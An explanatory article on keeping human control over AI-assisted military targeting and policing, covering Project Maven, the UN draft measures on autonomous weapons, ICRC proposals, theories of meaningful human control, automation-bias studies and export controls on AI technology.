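# Human control over military and state uses of AI, and restrictions on supplying advanced technology to autocratic or aggressive states

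## What the two safeguards are and which decisions they concern

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to attack in war and whom to watch, stop or arrest at home. The debate over how to prevent its misuse is dominated by two safeguards, human control and restrictions on supply. Human control means laws, orders and designs that keep a person in charge of a decision to kill, detain or watch someone. Under restrictions on supply, states that make advanced technology withhold it from governments they expect to use it for repression or conquest. Diplomats have discussed human control over autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. Supply restrictions are older; during the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept a common list of goods, including computers, that their companies could not freely sell to the Soviet bloc.

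### One strike, step by step

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes how soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps studied satellite images at a command post in North Carolina in the summer of 2020. An AI program had scanned the same images and picked out a decommissioned tank as a target. The soldiers checked and confirmed the choice, and the system then sent a message to a HIMARS, a truck that fires rockets. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon tool for searching drone footage. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, comes from the software company Palantir and now supports American commands around the world.

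Soldiers call the sequence from detection to destruction the kill chain. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* divides it into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. Dividing it instead into finding, identifying, selecting, approving, engaging and assessing makes approval a separate step, which helps to locate human control.

AI now does much of the work of finding targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that in the American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. Identification means establishing what an object is and exactly where it is. Ukraine's Avengers platform, which was trained on combat footage, identifies 70 percent of enemy military equipment in live video,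 by the ministry's own count. That figure does not show how often the software mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one, the error that matters most to civilians.

Selection involves choosing a target and the weapon to hit it with. Maven can sort targets by type, rank them by importance, name the friendly unit best placed to strike and suggest a munition. An officer then reviews the recommendation and either authorises the strike or forwards the file for further approval, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US forces in the Iran campaign, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

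*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) explains that after approval, Maven automatically sends the target data and the fire order to the artillery unit. After the strike, Maven can review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

So AI takes part in every step except approval. That exception matters less than it seems to, because the officer who approves sees what the earlier steps have produced. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes a chain of different algorithms, each with its own flaws, whose outputs feed into one another. It is also not always possible to trace the software's role afterwards. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes.

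Armies want this software chiefly for its speed. Coordinating a fire mission by hand could take Ukrainian forces 15 to 20 minutes or longer. With Maven, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of some 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army leaders hope that firing units will make a thousand targeting decisions an hour, as Probasco reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

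### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officers describe the human role by where it sits in the loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the specific action. The rocket launcher in North Carolina got its message only after the soldiers had confirmed the tank. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Some warships' close-in guns work this way against incoming missiles because a crew would be too slow to approve each shot. With a human out of the loop, the system selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator.

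According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a "fire and forget" missile counts as having a human in the loop under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Although the missile guides itself, a person has picked the target.

The labels identify when a person could act but give very little information about how well. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that supervision can be so limited that a human "on the loop" is effectively out of it. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) proposes that the Pentagon stop evaluating AI by these labels and instead ask how, and how far, people keep control of a system. This criticism seems right when the labels are used to measure safety, but they are still useful for describing where in a sequence a person stands. Meaningful human control depends on that person having the information, time, authority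 and ability to decide, and being accountable for the result.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator intervening in those tasks, according to the provisional definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems. A person may set the parameters beforehand, but the weapon applies force when its sensors register something that fits a general target profile, such as the shape, heat signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly who or what the weapon will strike, or when or where, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) stresses in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A weapon can work this way without AI,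 as landmines do.

A decision-support system, such as Maven, is software that proposes targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares how these systems and autonomous weapons can go wrong. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

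Decision support therefore looks safer for any single error, but it influences much more of an operation. Autonomous weapons operate only while a mission is under way, whereas decision-support software can shape the target list days earlier and the damage assessment afterwards. The human check also depends on the person's readiness to disagree, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, reduces that readiness.

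The same weapon can count as autonomous or not, depending on its mode. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. The classification matters because the UN draft covers only autonomous weapons. It does not cover software such as Maven, even if that software helps to prepare many strikes.

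### The legal duties behind an approval

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places three duties on people who plan or order an attack. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", in the words of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. Precaution requires them to do what is feasible to verify the target, spare civilians and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

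The ICRC holds that people must make these judgements and cannot delegate them to a machine. An officer using a decision-support system makes them about a particular target, based on what the screen displays. A commander using an autonomous weapon has to make them in advance, for every strike the weapon might carry out in the area and period in which it is active. That may be feasible for a gun that fires only at incoming missiles over open sea. It is far harder in a street, where a fighter may surrender or fall wounded between the weapon's activation and its strike. The US government, however, argued in a 2018 white paper cited by the Congressional Research Service that automated identification and engagement can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Both positions can be true of different weapons in different places, which is why much of the debate is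 about limits on where and against what an autonomous weapon may operate.

### A decision at home

Policing has a similar sequence. Suppose a camera films the crowd at a railway station. Software finds the faces, compares them with a watch list and reports a match. It may add information from other databases about the person's journeys, messages, debts and friends. An officer decides whether to make an arrest, which a court may later review in countries where courts are able to do so. As long as the officer decides, the software is a decision-support system. If a match automatically locks a ticket gate or cancels a travel permit, there is no longer a human in the loop.

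The law on force is stricter in domestic policing than on the battlefield. Human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and the ICRC (2026) warned in a working paper that anti-personnel autonomous weapons would likely be incompatible with that standard if police used them. Soldiers may lawfully attack enemy combatants because of their status, but police may not shoot a suspect because a database lists the suspect's name. Yet much of the harm in domestic use involves no force. The decision to watch people comes before any decision to use force, and a camera network applies it to everyone in view before an officer has considered any of them.

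### Dual-use technology and export control

Supply restrictions concern an earlier decision, whether a government gets the technology. This decision is complicated because most AI is dual-use, meaning that the same item serves civilian and military or police purposes. A chip that trains a model to read X-rays can also train one to recognise tanks. Maven grew out of commercial technology, and Probasco found that at least 21 private software and AI companies, including IBM and Microsoft, had helped build it. In late 2024 Claude, a general-purpose language model from Anthropic, became part of the system, though the Pentagon later barred Anthropic in a dispute over what the military could use the model for.

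Governments usually restrict supply through export controls, which legally require suppliers to obtain a government licence before providing listed goods, software or services abroad. Licensing officials consider what the item can do, who will receive it and what the recipient is likely to do with it. US rules for AI chips set thresholds by computing power. A licence also requires human approval, but officials give it long before any strike or arrest and have to guess at uses the buyer may not have considered yet.

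### Autocratic states and aggressive states

Arguments for supply restrictions often fail to distinguish autocratic states from aggressive ones. In an autocratic state, citizens cannot vote the rulers out and courts cannot restrain them. An aggressive state, under the definition of aggression the UN General Assembly adopted in 1974, uses armed force against the sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence of another state.

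Turkmenistan is autocratic but not aggressive. A father and then his son have held the presidency since 2007, and the government tolerates no organised opposition, but it has kept out of foreign wars, and the UN General Assembly recognised its permanent neutrality in 1995. Democracies can start wars too. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, called the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 illegal, while the American and British governments argued that earlier Security Council resolutions had authorised it. Russia has been both autocratic and aggressive since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

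A supplier worried about aggression would withhold guidance electronics, drone parts and targeting software, while one worried about repression would withhold face recognition, interception equipment and software that joins police databases together. An embargo triggered only by an invasion would not cover a repressive state that invades no one, such as Turkmenistan, and a ban on surveillance tools would do little to protect an aggressor's neighbours. Advanced chips serve both purposes, so a single rule on chips has to address both concerns. An elected government can also put AI to autocratic use, by using it to watch, coerce or exclude its own people or to hold power unlawfully, and restrictions based on a list of autocracies would not cover it.

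### How the safeguards fit together

Human control binds governments willing to accept it. Ukraine's defence ministry says it keeps a human in the loop, and Brave1, the state's defence-technology cluster, gives grants only to developers who comply with its rules on the ethical use of AI. A government that didn't want this limit could remove the approval step from its software, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Supply restrictions are meant for such governments and don't require the buyer's consent, but they work only if the seller has something the buyer can neither make nor get elsewhere.

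A government can restrict what others buy while resisting binding rules on its own weapons. A UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons won the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that when a round of UN talks ended in November 2026, opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had weakened the agreement and left open whether future measures would be legally binding. The United States is also the leading user of export controls on AI chips.

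One clause of the UN draft combines the two safeguards. States would refrain from transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, except in small quantities for training and countermeasures. A seller would have to assess whether a weapon can be used lawfully, but the clause leaves it to export control to address whether a particular buyer would use it that way.

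## What makes human control meaningful

In March 2013 a British defence minister promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But the Ministry of Defence's own doctrine made it unclear what this promise ruled out. A 2011 note on unmanned aircraft had described letting an aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without asking a person, as "only a small technical step". According to the note, this would be entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

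*Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for legal limits on weapons, proposed a stricter standard of "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with putting human control at the centre of the debate on autonomous weapons.

### Why pressing a button is not enough

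A person sets some parameters for every mission, even with a fully autonomous weapon. If that counted as human control, the British promise of human control would have excluded no weapons. Article 36 therefore listed minimum requirements for control. Operators and planners need information about the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object, the aim of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects the weapon will have there. A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must also be accountable for the outcome.

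An "individual attack" may cover several objects, such as the vehicles in a convoy. But on this view, control stops being meaningful when a single activation leads to several attacks that each need a new assessment of the target, its surroundings and the likely effects.

Pressing a button satisfies only the requirement of action. Article 36 (2015) insisted that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells them to. An operator might see a red box around a vehicle and a ten-second countdown, without knowing why the software drew the box or who is in the street behind the vehicle. Pressing the button helps cause the strike, but she would also have pressed it if the box had been around a school bus. This problem exists even without automation bias.

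Meaningful control can't require slow deliberation over every shot either. A post on Just Security, a website on law and security, pointed out that any usable definition has to fit the way armed forces already fight, and that a fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide. A definition also has to address the three worries that the post identified behind the demand for meaningful control: that nobody will be accountable, that people will off-load moral responsibility for killing, and that weapons will run out of control.

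### Tracking and tracing

The most influential attempt to define meaningful human control is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), by two philosophers at Delft University of Technology. They built on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of when a person is responsible for an ordinary action. On that account, the process leading to the action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. A man with severe agoraphobia fails the first condition if he sees someone hurt in the street and recognises that he ought to help, but can't leave the house. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which a commander acts, and apply both conditions to the commander and weapon together.

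Their tracking condition is that the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. They borrow its logic from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be the statement "children are present at the target". A system tracks P if two conditionals hold:

- if P were true, the system would register that children are present;
- if P were false, the system would not register that children are present.

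The system's behaviour must follow the reasons of the people behind it. If the presence of children gives a commander reason to call off an attack, the system has to hold its fire.

The "if … were" form is important because a good record doesn't prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an image classifier that learns to tell wolves from huskies and gets every new photograph right. It is actually detecting snow, which lay behind most of the wolves in its training pictures, so it would mistake a husky in snow for a wolf. To discover this, a tester has to show it huskies in snow and wolves on grass. The equivalent for a weapon is a trial with decoys, civilian look-alikes and unfamiliar terrain. No classifier will pass every such trial, and the philosophers accept that someone must set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose, though they don't propose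 a figure.

The tracing condition requires that the system's conduct can be traced to at least one person who designed or uses it, and who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible. A drunk driver may have been unable to steer at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible because they decided to drink. Similarly, a commander who can no longer stop a munition may still be responsible for launching it.

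Tracing requires the same person to understand both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers know exactly where the software fails but assume that commanders will decide when to use it. The commanders accept that the decision is theirs, but they overrate the software because they were poorly trained. There is then a responsibility gap, even though everyone has acted in good faith. Tracing also helps prevent harm, since a person who knows the weapon's limits and expects to be held responsible for its use has a motive to stop a bad launch.

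A commander who knows that a weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians, and uses it anyway for military advantage, satisfies both conditions, because the weapon does what she wants and the crime can be traced to her. Atrocities can therefore be committed under meaningful human control, so rules on control must be accompanied by rules on what commanders may do with it.

### The five measures in the UN draft

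The 18 December 2025 draft text from the UN's GGE on LAWS uses a different phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". When delegations discussed the two terms online in May 2025, Australia explained judgement as commanders' decisions, including whether to use a particular system in a particular operation, and control as the measures that determine a weapon's effects, from design and testing to the limits set for a mission. Under paragraph 6 of the draft's Box III, such judgement and control is needed to comply with international law. Paragraph 7 lists five measures by which states "should" ensure it, and the list is open to additions.

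Measure A is a responsible chain of command. A human has to assess the legal obligations, in particular the effects of letting the system identify, select and engage targets, and give due regard to ethical considerations. This measure is close to tracing, but every organised army already has a chain of command, and the measure doesn't specify what anyone in that chain must know. Other parts of the draft partly fill this gap by saying that states should test the weapons in realistic simulations, train commanders and operators in the weapons' capabilities and limitations, and provide understandable interfaces.

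Measure B has the most practical content. It requires the people responsible for the weapon to be able to anticipate and control its effects, through means such as limits on the types of target, the duration and geographical area of the operation, and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself. It gives no figures for these limits.

Measure C prevents the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. The commander's approval and the test results both depend on the weapon behaving in a certain way. If the software rewrites its target profile in flight, they no longer apply. The ICRC argues that such a change would require a new legal review.

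Under measure D, states should ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "and/or" permits a munition that nobody can recall, as long as it eventually disarms itself. The ICRC would accept self-destruction as a substitute only where supervision and recall are not feasible. Human Rights Watch said in the May 2025 discussion that even a kill switch helps only if the operator has enough time to use it.

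Measure E confines the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects, to reduce the likelihood of harm to civilians. It overlaps with B, which offers limits as ways of achieving control, but E is firmer because it sets two limits outright. By July 2026 the draft no longer included the restriction to military objects, and in November the parties gave the experts two more years to draw up an instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

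### Two further limits from the Red Cross

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports the measures that survived and also calls on states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to allow the remaining ones to attack only objects that are military by nature.

The case for protecting people rests on how quickly a person's legal status can change. A soldier who is wounded or surrenders becomes unlawful to attack within seconds. Countries have not agreed on a gesture of surrender. The ICRC's position paper notes that Belgium and France read a white flag as an intention to surrender, whereas Canada and the United States read it as an intention to negotiate. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises his hands may look, to a sensor, much like one who is about to shoulder it. A civilian's protection can depend on motive, which a target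 profile cannot contain. Someone who steals weapons from an army base to sell them remains protected, while someone who steals them for the enemy is taking part in the fighting and loses protection while doing so.

Scale makes this worse, because a swarm that cannot recognise surrender might leave no survivors, which could violate the old rule against denying quarter. The ICRC also fears that such weapons would reach police forces, armed groups and criminals. The ICRC has a precedent in landmines, which states restricted in 1980 and restricted further in 1996. States found these limits insufficient and in 1997 adopted a ban on mines that a person sets off, though anti-vehicle mines remained lawful. The ICRC now proposes applying the same logic to newer machines, with wording that would cover any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons".

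Campaigners want the same ban. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends it but would leave it for formal negotiations so as not to endanger the text. The ICRC's argument covers soldiers as well as civilians, because soldiers can surrender or fall wounded. It therefore still applies where a military planner might object that there are no civilians to endanger, such as a fortified line after an evacuation.

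Its other demand is that autonomous weapons be used only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects are lawful targets only while they are put to military use. A hotel becomes one while troops sleep in it, and a bus while it carries them to the front, but both may be civilian again before the weapon arrives. Objects that are military by nature are also easier to recognise. A weapon that identifies a particular class of submarine by its sound is unlikely to hit a merchant ship, but one that targets the utility trucks enemy soldiers have taken over may well hit the same model of truck full of fleeing families. The rule would restrict an army whose enemy moves in ordinary pick-ups. That army could still attack the pick-ups, but a person would have to choose each one.

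### The same munition at sea and over a town

Some invented numbers show what these limits do. Take a munition that circles over an area, listens for the signals of air-defence radars and dives on the source. A navy sends it over open sea for 20 minutes, where it meets two civilian objects, both merchant ships with navigation radars. An army sends the same munition over a town for six hours, where it meets 3,000 civilian objects that emit signals of some sort, such as phone masts, boats in the harbour and the airport's radar. Let N be the number of civilian objects it meets and f the share of them that it mistakes for a military radar and attacks. The expected number of wrongful engagements is about N × f. If f is one in a thousand in both places:

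- over the sea, 2 × 0.001 = 0.002, or one wrongful engagement in 500 missions;
- over the town, 3,000 × 0.001 = 3 in a single mission.

The figure of three assumes that a new munition replaces each one spent. A munition with a single warhead can strike only once. If its errors are independent and no real radar attracts it first, the chance that it strikes a civilian object is 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is about 95 percent over the town and 0.2 percent over the sea.

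Better recognition software could in principle make the town as safe as the sea, but f would have to fall to one error in 1.5 million objects, a 1,500-fold improvement. Limits on use can achieve the same reduction in risk more easily. If the munition meets new objects at a steady rate, a timer that cuts the mission over the town from six hours to 20 minutes reduces N to about 167 and the expected number of wrongful engagements to 0.17, an 18-fold reduction. Moving the 20-minute mission from the town to the sea reduces the risk by a further factor of 83.

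| Measure | Effect on N | Effect on f |
|---|---|---|
| A: chain of command and legal assessment by a human | None directly | None directly |
| B: limits on duration, area and number of engagements | Lowers it | None |
| B: limits on types of target | None | Lowers it if the permitted types look unlike civilian objects |
| C: no self-modification of the mission | Prevents growth beyond what the commander approved | Prevents drift away from the tested value |
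| D: deactivation or self-destruction | Lowers it if it happens in time | None |
| E: defined perimeter | Lowers it | None |
| E: military objects only | None | Lowers it if those objects are distinctive |
| ICRC: no weapons aimed at people | Takes people out of the count of possible triggers | Removes the hardest identifications |
| ICRC: only objects military by nature | None | Lowers it |

A cap on engagements lowers N because the search ends when the weapon reaches the cap. Measure C doesn't improve the weapon, but it safeguards the other rows because a commander could not rely on either number without it.

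The chain of command looks useless in this table because the formula counts only mistaken strikes, and leaves out the judgement of whether a correct strike would do excessive harm. Suppose the munition correctly finds an enemy radar parked beside a block of flats. The strike adds nothing to N × f, but the harm to the people in the flats may be excessive, and somebody has to judge that before the launch. The formula also understates the munition's mistakes over the town, where f would probably be higher than at sea because civilian signals are denser and the enemy may broadcast false ones.

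### The charge of vagueness

Varella (2025), in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, records that Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" at the May meeting. Russia considered it subjective. The United States argued that IHL contains no such requirement, that states already understand phrases about human control differently, and that combining judgement and control in one standard would leave more room for disagreement. It wanted the experts to spell out existing legal duties and specific measures for meeting them. South Korea shared the concern and asked for at least a footnote or a one-page explanation if the phrase stayed.

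UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, noticed early on that people were repeating "meaningful human control" without the words "over individual attacks". Some might mean control over a weapon system, others control over its critical functions, and others control over each attack. These can require quite different things. For example, a navy may be able to switch off a ship's gun without controlling any particular burst of fire.

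Article 36's delegate told the Americans that "meaningful human control" is shorthand and that more specific rules give it substance. Austria suggested an annex with examples of good practice and said states had introduced new concepts for new weapons before, as in the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Britain conceded that international humanitarian law doesn't list human control as a separate duty but argued that people cannot comply with the law without it.

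The objection is right about the phrase alone but much weaker once the five measures are attached. An inspector with access to a munition could check whether it has a timer, stays inside its perimeter and can alter its own target list. Nobody has agreed how many minutes or square kilometres are too many. But soldiers already work under a rule against "excessive" civilian harm that sets no number, and the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is no more exact. States can also set numerical limits when they want to. A weapon escapes the ban on cluster munitions only if, among other conditions, it carries no more than nine submunitions, each built to find and attack one object.

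### Control exercised before the launch

Scholars also disagree about when a human must be involved. The philosopher Peter Asaro holds that a human operator must make a decision close to the time of each attack. Mark Roorda, whose argument Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, replies that commanders who follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, keep sufficient control even if nobody takes part at the moment of engagement. He reasons that they will send the weapon only where it can behave as they intend, and that they are clearly to blame if they send it elsewhere.

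Many governments lean towards Roorda's view. In Varella's record of the May meeting, Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects a target. Australia thought control at the moment of engagement would not always be necessary. France thought people should exercise control by developing and programming the weapon and defining its mission, though it accepted that some situations require more direct control during use. Human Rights Watch disagreed, arguing that control should come "at the time of attack, not long before", because a commander can't weigh civilian harm against military advantage in a scene that has since changed.

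Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, because neither tracking nor tracing requires a person to be nearby in time or space. But they doubt that existing procedures give commanders the understanding that tracing demands. A procedure can require a general to consider a question without making the general able to assess it. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before deploying such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that battlespace, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators understand it.

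An earlier decision can be enough, but only if the judgement behind it still holds when the weapon strikes. A navy that checks the shipping before launching a weapon at sea can be fairly confident that nothing important will change in the next 20 minutes. Over a town, a school day may end, a market may open and a radar crew may drive away within six hours. At the meeting, Ireland made a similar distinction between open water and populated places. The ICRC concludes that a commander can assess every possible strike in advance only if strict limits keep the number of possibilities small.

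Human Rights Watch was uneasy about using autonomous weapons even in remote places, because weapons made for those places may spread or be misused elsewhere. That risk is a serious reason to control who gets the weapons, but it doesn't show that a person must approve each shot at sea. Last-second approval would not help much if the person were only pressing a button.

### If the machine is more accurate

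The accuracy objection is harder to answer because it concerns the safety of the civilians whom human control is meant to protect. At a UN meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate argued that lethal autonomous weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce harmful effects. The United States has made a similar case. Soldiers get tired, frightened and vengeful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a human crew mistakes five civilian objects in a thousand for military ones and the machine mistakes one. If each examines all 3,000 objects in the town, the crew makes 15 wrongful attacks and the machine makes three. Insisting on the crew as a matter of principle would then lead to 12 more attacks on civilian objects.

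The comparison assumes that N stays the same, but it probably wouldn't. A crew that has to look at each object might get through 400 in the time the machine takes for 3,000. The crew would then be expected to make two wrongful attacks and the machine three, even though the crew has the worse error rate. A fair comparison would also include the real radars each found, and the machine might do better on that count. Still, a lower error rate per object does not by itself mean fewer dead civilians, because automation lets an army attack many more targets.

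The measured value of f also depends on the conditions testers choose, and an enemy has every incentive to create different ones. The snow-spotting classifier had a perfect record until someone changed the background. Human errors tend to differ from person to person, but if a recognition model confuses one type of civilian radar with a military one, every copy will make the same mistake on the same day.

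Accuracy helps a weapon meet the rule of distinction more than the rule of proportionality. Article 36 argued that no one can specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies, so proportionality requires a moral judgement from someone who could have chosen otherwise. Even if a machine identifies radars perfectly, someone must still judge whether destroying one justifies the harm to people in the flats next door. Some opponents go further and agree with the Holy See that it is wrong for any machine to control whether a human being lives or dies. No error rate or experiment could change their minds or prove them wrong.

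A government that accepts the accuracy argument can still keep people in control by using the better software to advise a crew, who can refuse its advice. The law on precautions may even favour this approach. The ICRC argues that if another feasible weapon would reduce civilian harm by letting a person intervene before the strike, the attacker may have to choose that weapon. The same duty could favour an autonomous weapon where it is the safer choice.

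The objection is strongest against a rule that a person must approve every shot, especially in missile defence, where the crew could die waiting for approval. It is weak against limits on time, place and type of target. A more accurate munition is still safer over the town for 20 minutes than for six hours, however good its software is.

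## Why a person who must approve may still not decide

A rule that a person must approve every strike or arrest prevents only the mistakes that person notices. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Whether they are right depends on how often the software makes mistakes and how many of them the reviewer catches.

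### The arithmetic of approval

Let N be the number of proposals the software makes, e the share that are wrong, and c the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer catches. Then:

wrong approvals = N × e × (1 − c)

Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches 20 of the wrong ones. She then approves the other 80. At 20 seconds per target, a disputed figure that also appears in reports from Gaza, the review takes a little over five and a half hours without a break. If she rejects no correct targets, 8.2 percent of her approved list is wrong, compared with 10 percent if she had approved everything unseen.

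Two things determine c. Let s be the share of errors that the material in front of her could reveal, and d the chance that she notices such an error in the time she has, so that c = s × d. A photograph may reveal that a supposed missile truck is a school bus. It can't reveal that the man at the wheel merely shares a name with a fighter. More invented numbers show how much this matters:

| Review of each proposal | s | d | c | Wrong approvals | Total time |
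|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds, software's own file | 25% | 80% | 20% | 80 | 5 h 33 min |
| 2 minutes, software's own file | 25% | 100% | 25% | 75 | 33 h 20 min |
| 2 minutes, with an independent source | 90% | 80% | 72% | 28 | 33 h 20 min |
| 5 minutes, with an independent source | 90% | 100% | 90% | 10 | 83 h 20 min |

Giving a reviewer six times as long with the same file saves only five people or objects from a wrongful strike, because the file contains no sign of most of the errors. Independent evidence prevents far more wrongful strikes, but the reviewer needs time to read it. The army would need 15 reviewers to finish the most careful review as quickly as the hurried one.

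The formula also doesn't cover options the software never proposed. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI can narrow a commander's options well before the commander realises there was a choice. A reviewer who rejects a bad option still cannot pick a better one that isn't on the list.

### How approval becomes a formality

A reviewer with many cases to decide can easily get into the habit of agreeing. In the example, someone who says yes to everything is right nine times out of ten and finishes early. Long shifts also make reviewers tired. *Dissociable effects of fatigue* found that people searching for undersea threats with the help of automatic cues became more confident in their false alarms when they were tired.

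A deadline then limits how much the reviewer can check. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, describes a commander with ninety seconds to act who must answer for AI recommendations he neither built nor reviewed and cannot fully audit. But time pressure doesn't always make people defer to AI more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. They gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent. The rate was much the same with and without time pressure, but their errors were larger when they had to hurry.

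Lack of independent information is harder to fix, because a reviewer often checks a proposal against a file that the same software put together. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them a language model's answer with its cited sources and let them revise. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But when their first answer was right and the model's was wrong, physicians who saw no support for the model in its citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a citation supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the study grouped these cases by how physicians read the citations, not by random assignment. Still, the result suggests that a wrong targeting proposal could be more dangerous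 when it comes with a file full of matching images and intercepts than when it comes with no evidence.

People lose skill over months of watching a machine work. Hawley (2017), drawing on more than 35 years as a psychologist working with Army air-defence systems, reports in *Patriot Wars* that operators who mostly monitor automation are slower to notice a fault and to take over, and that they may lose basic proficiency from lack of practice. People can also pick up a machine's mistakes. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away.

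Overruling the software also carries a personal risk. If an officer doubts that a proposed target is a rocket launcher and rejects it, and the launcher later kills soldiers, the record shows that she dismissed a correct warning. If she approves a wrong target, she can say that the software recommended it and that she followed the procedure. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than for the others, and some of it suggests the opposite. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research in which people blamed harmful acts more than harmful failures to act, which should make it easier to refuse a strike. Officers do sometimes distrust the machine, as they did during false nuclear alarms in the Cold War.

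### What experiments have measured

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested reliance on AI advice with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's military aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they tried to identify ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

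People with the least background in AI changed their answer after getting the AI's advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a middling background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. Participants who had failed every practice round switched more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score. Telling participants that the AI had been extensively tested mainly swayed those who already trusted AI. These figures measure reliance rather than error, because a switch could follow good or bad advice.

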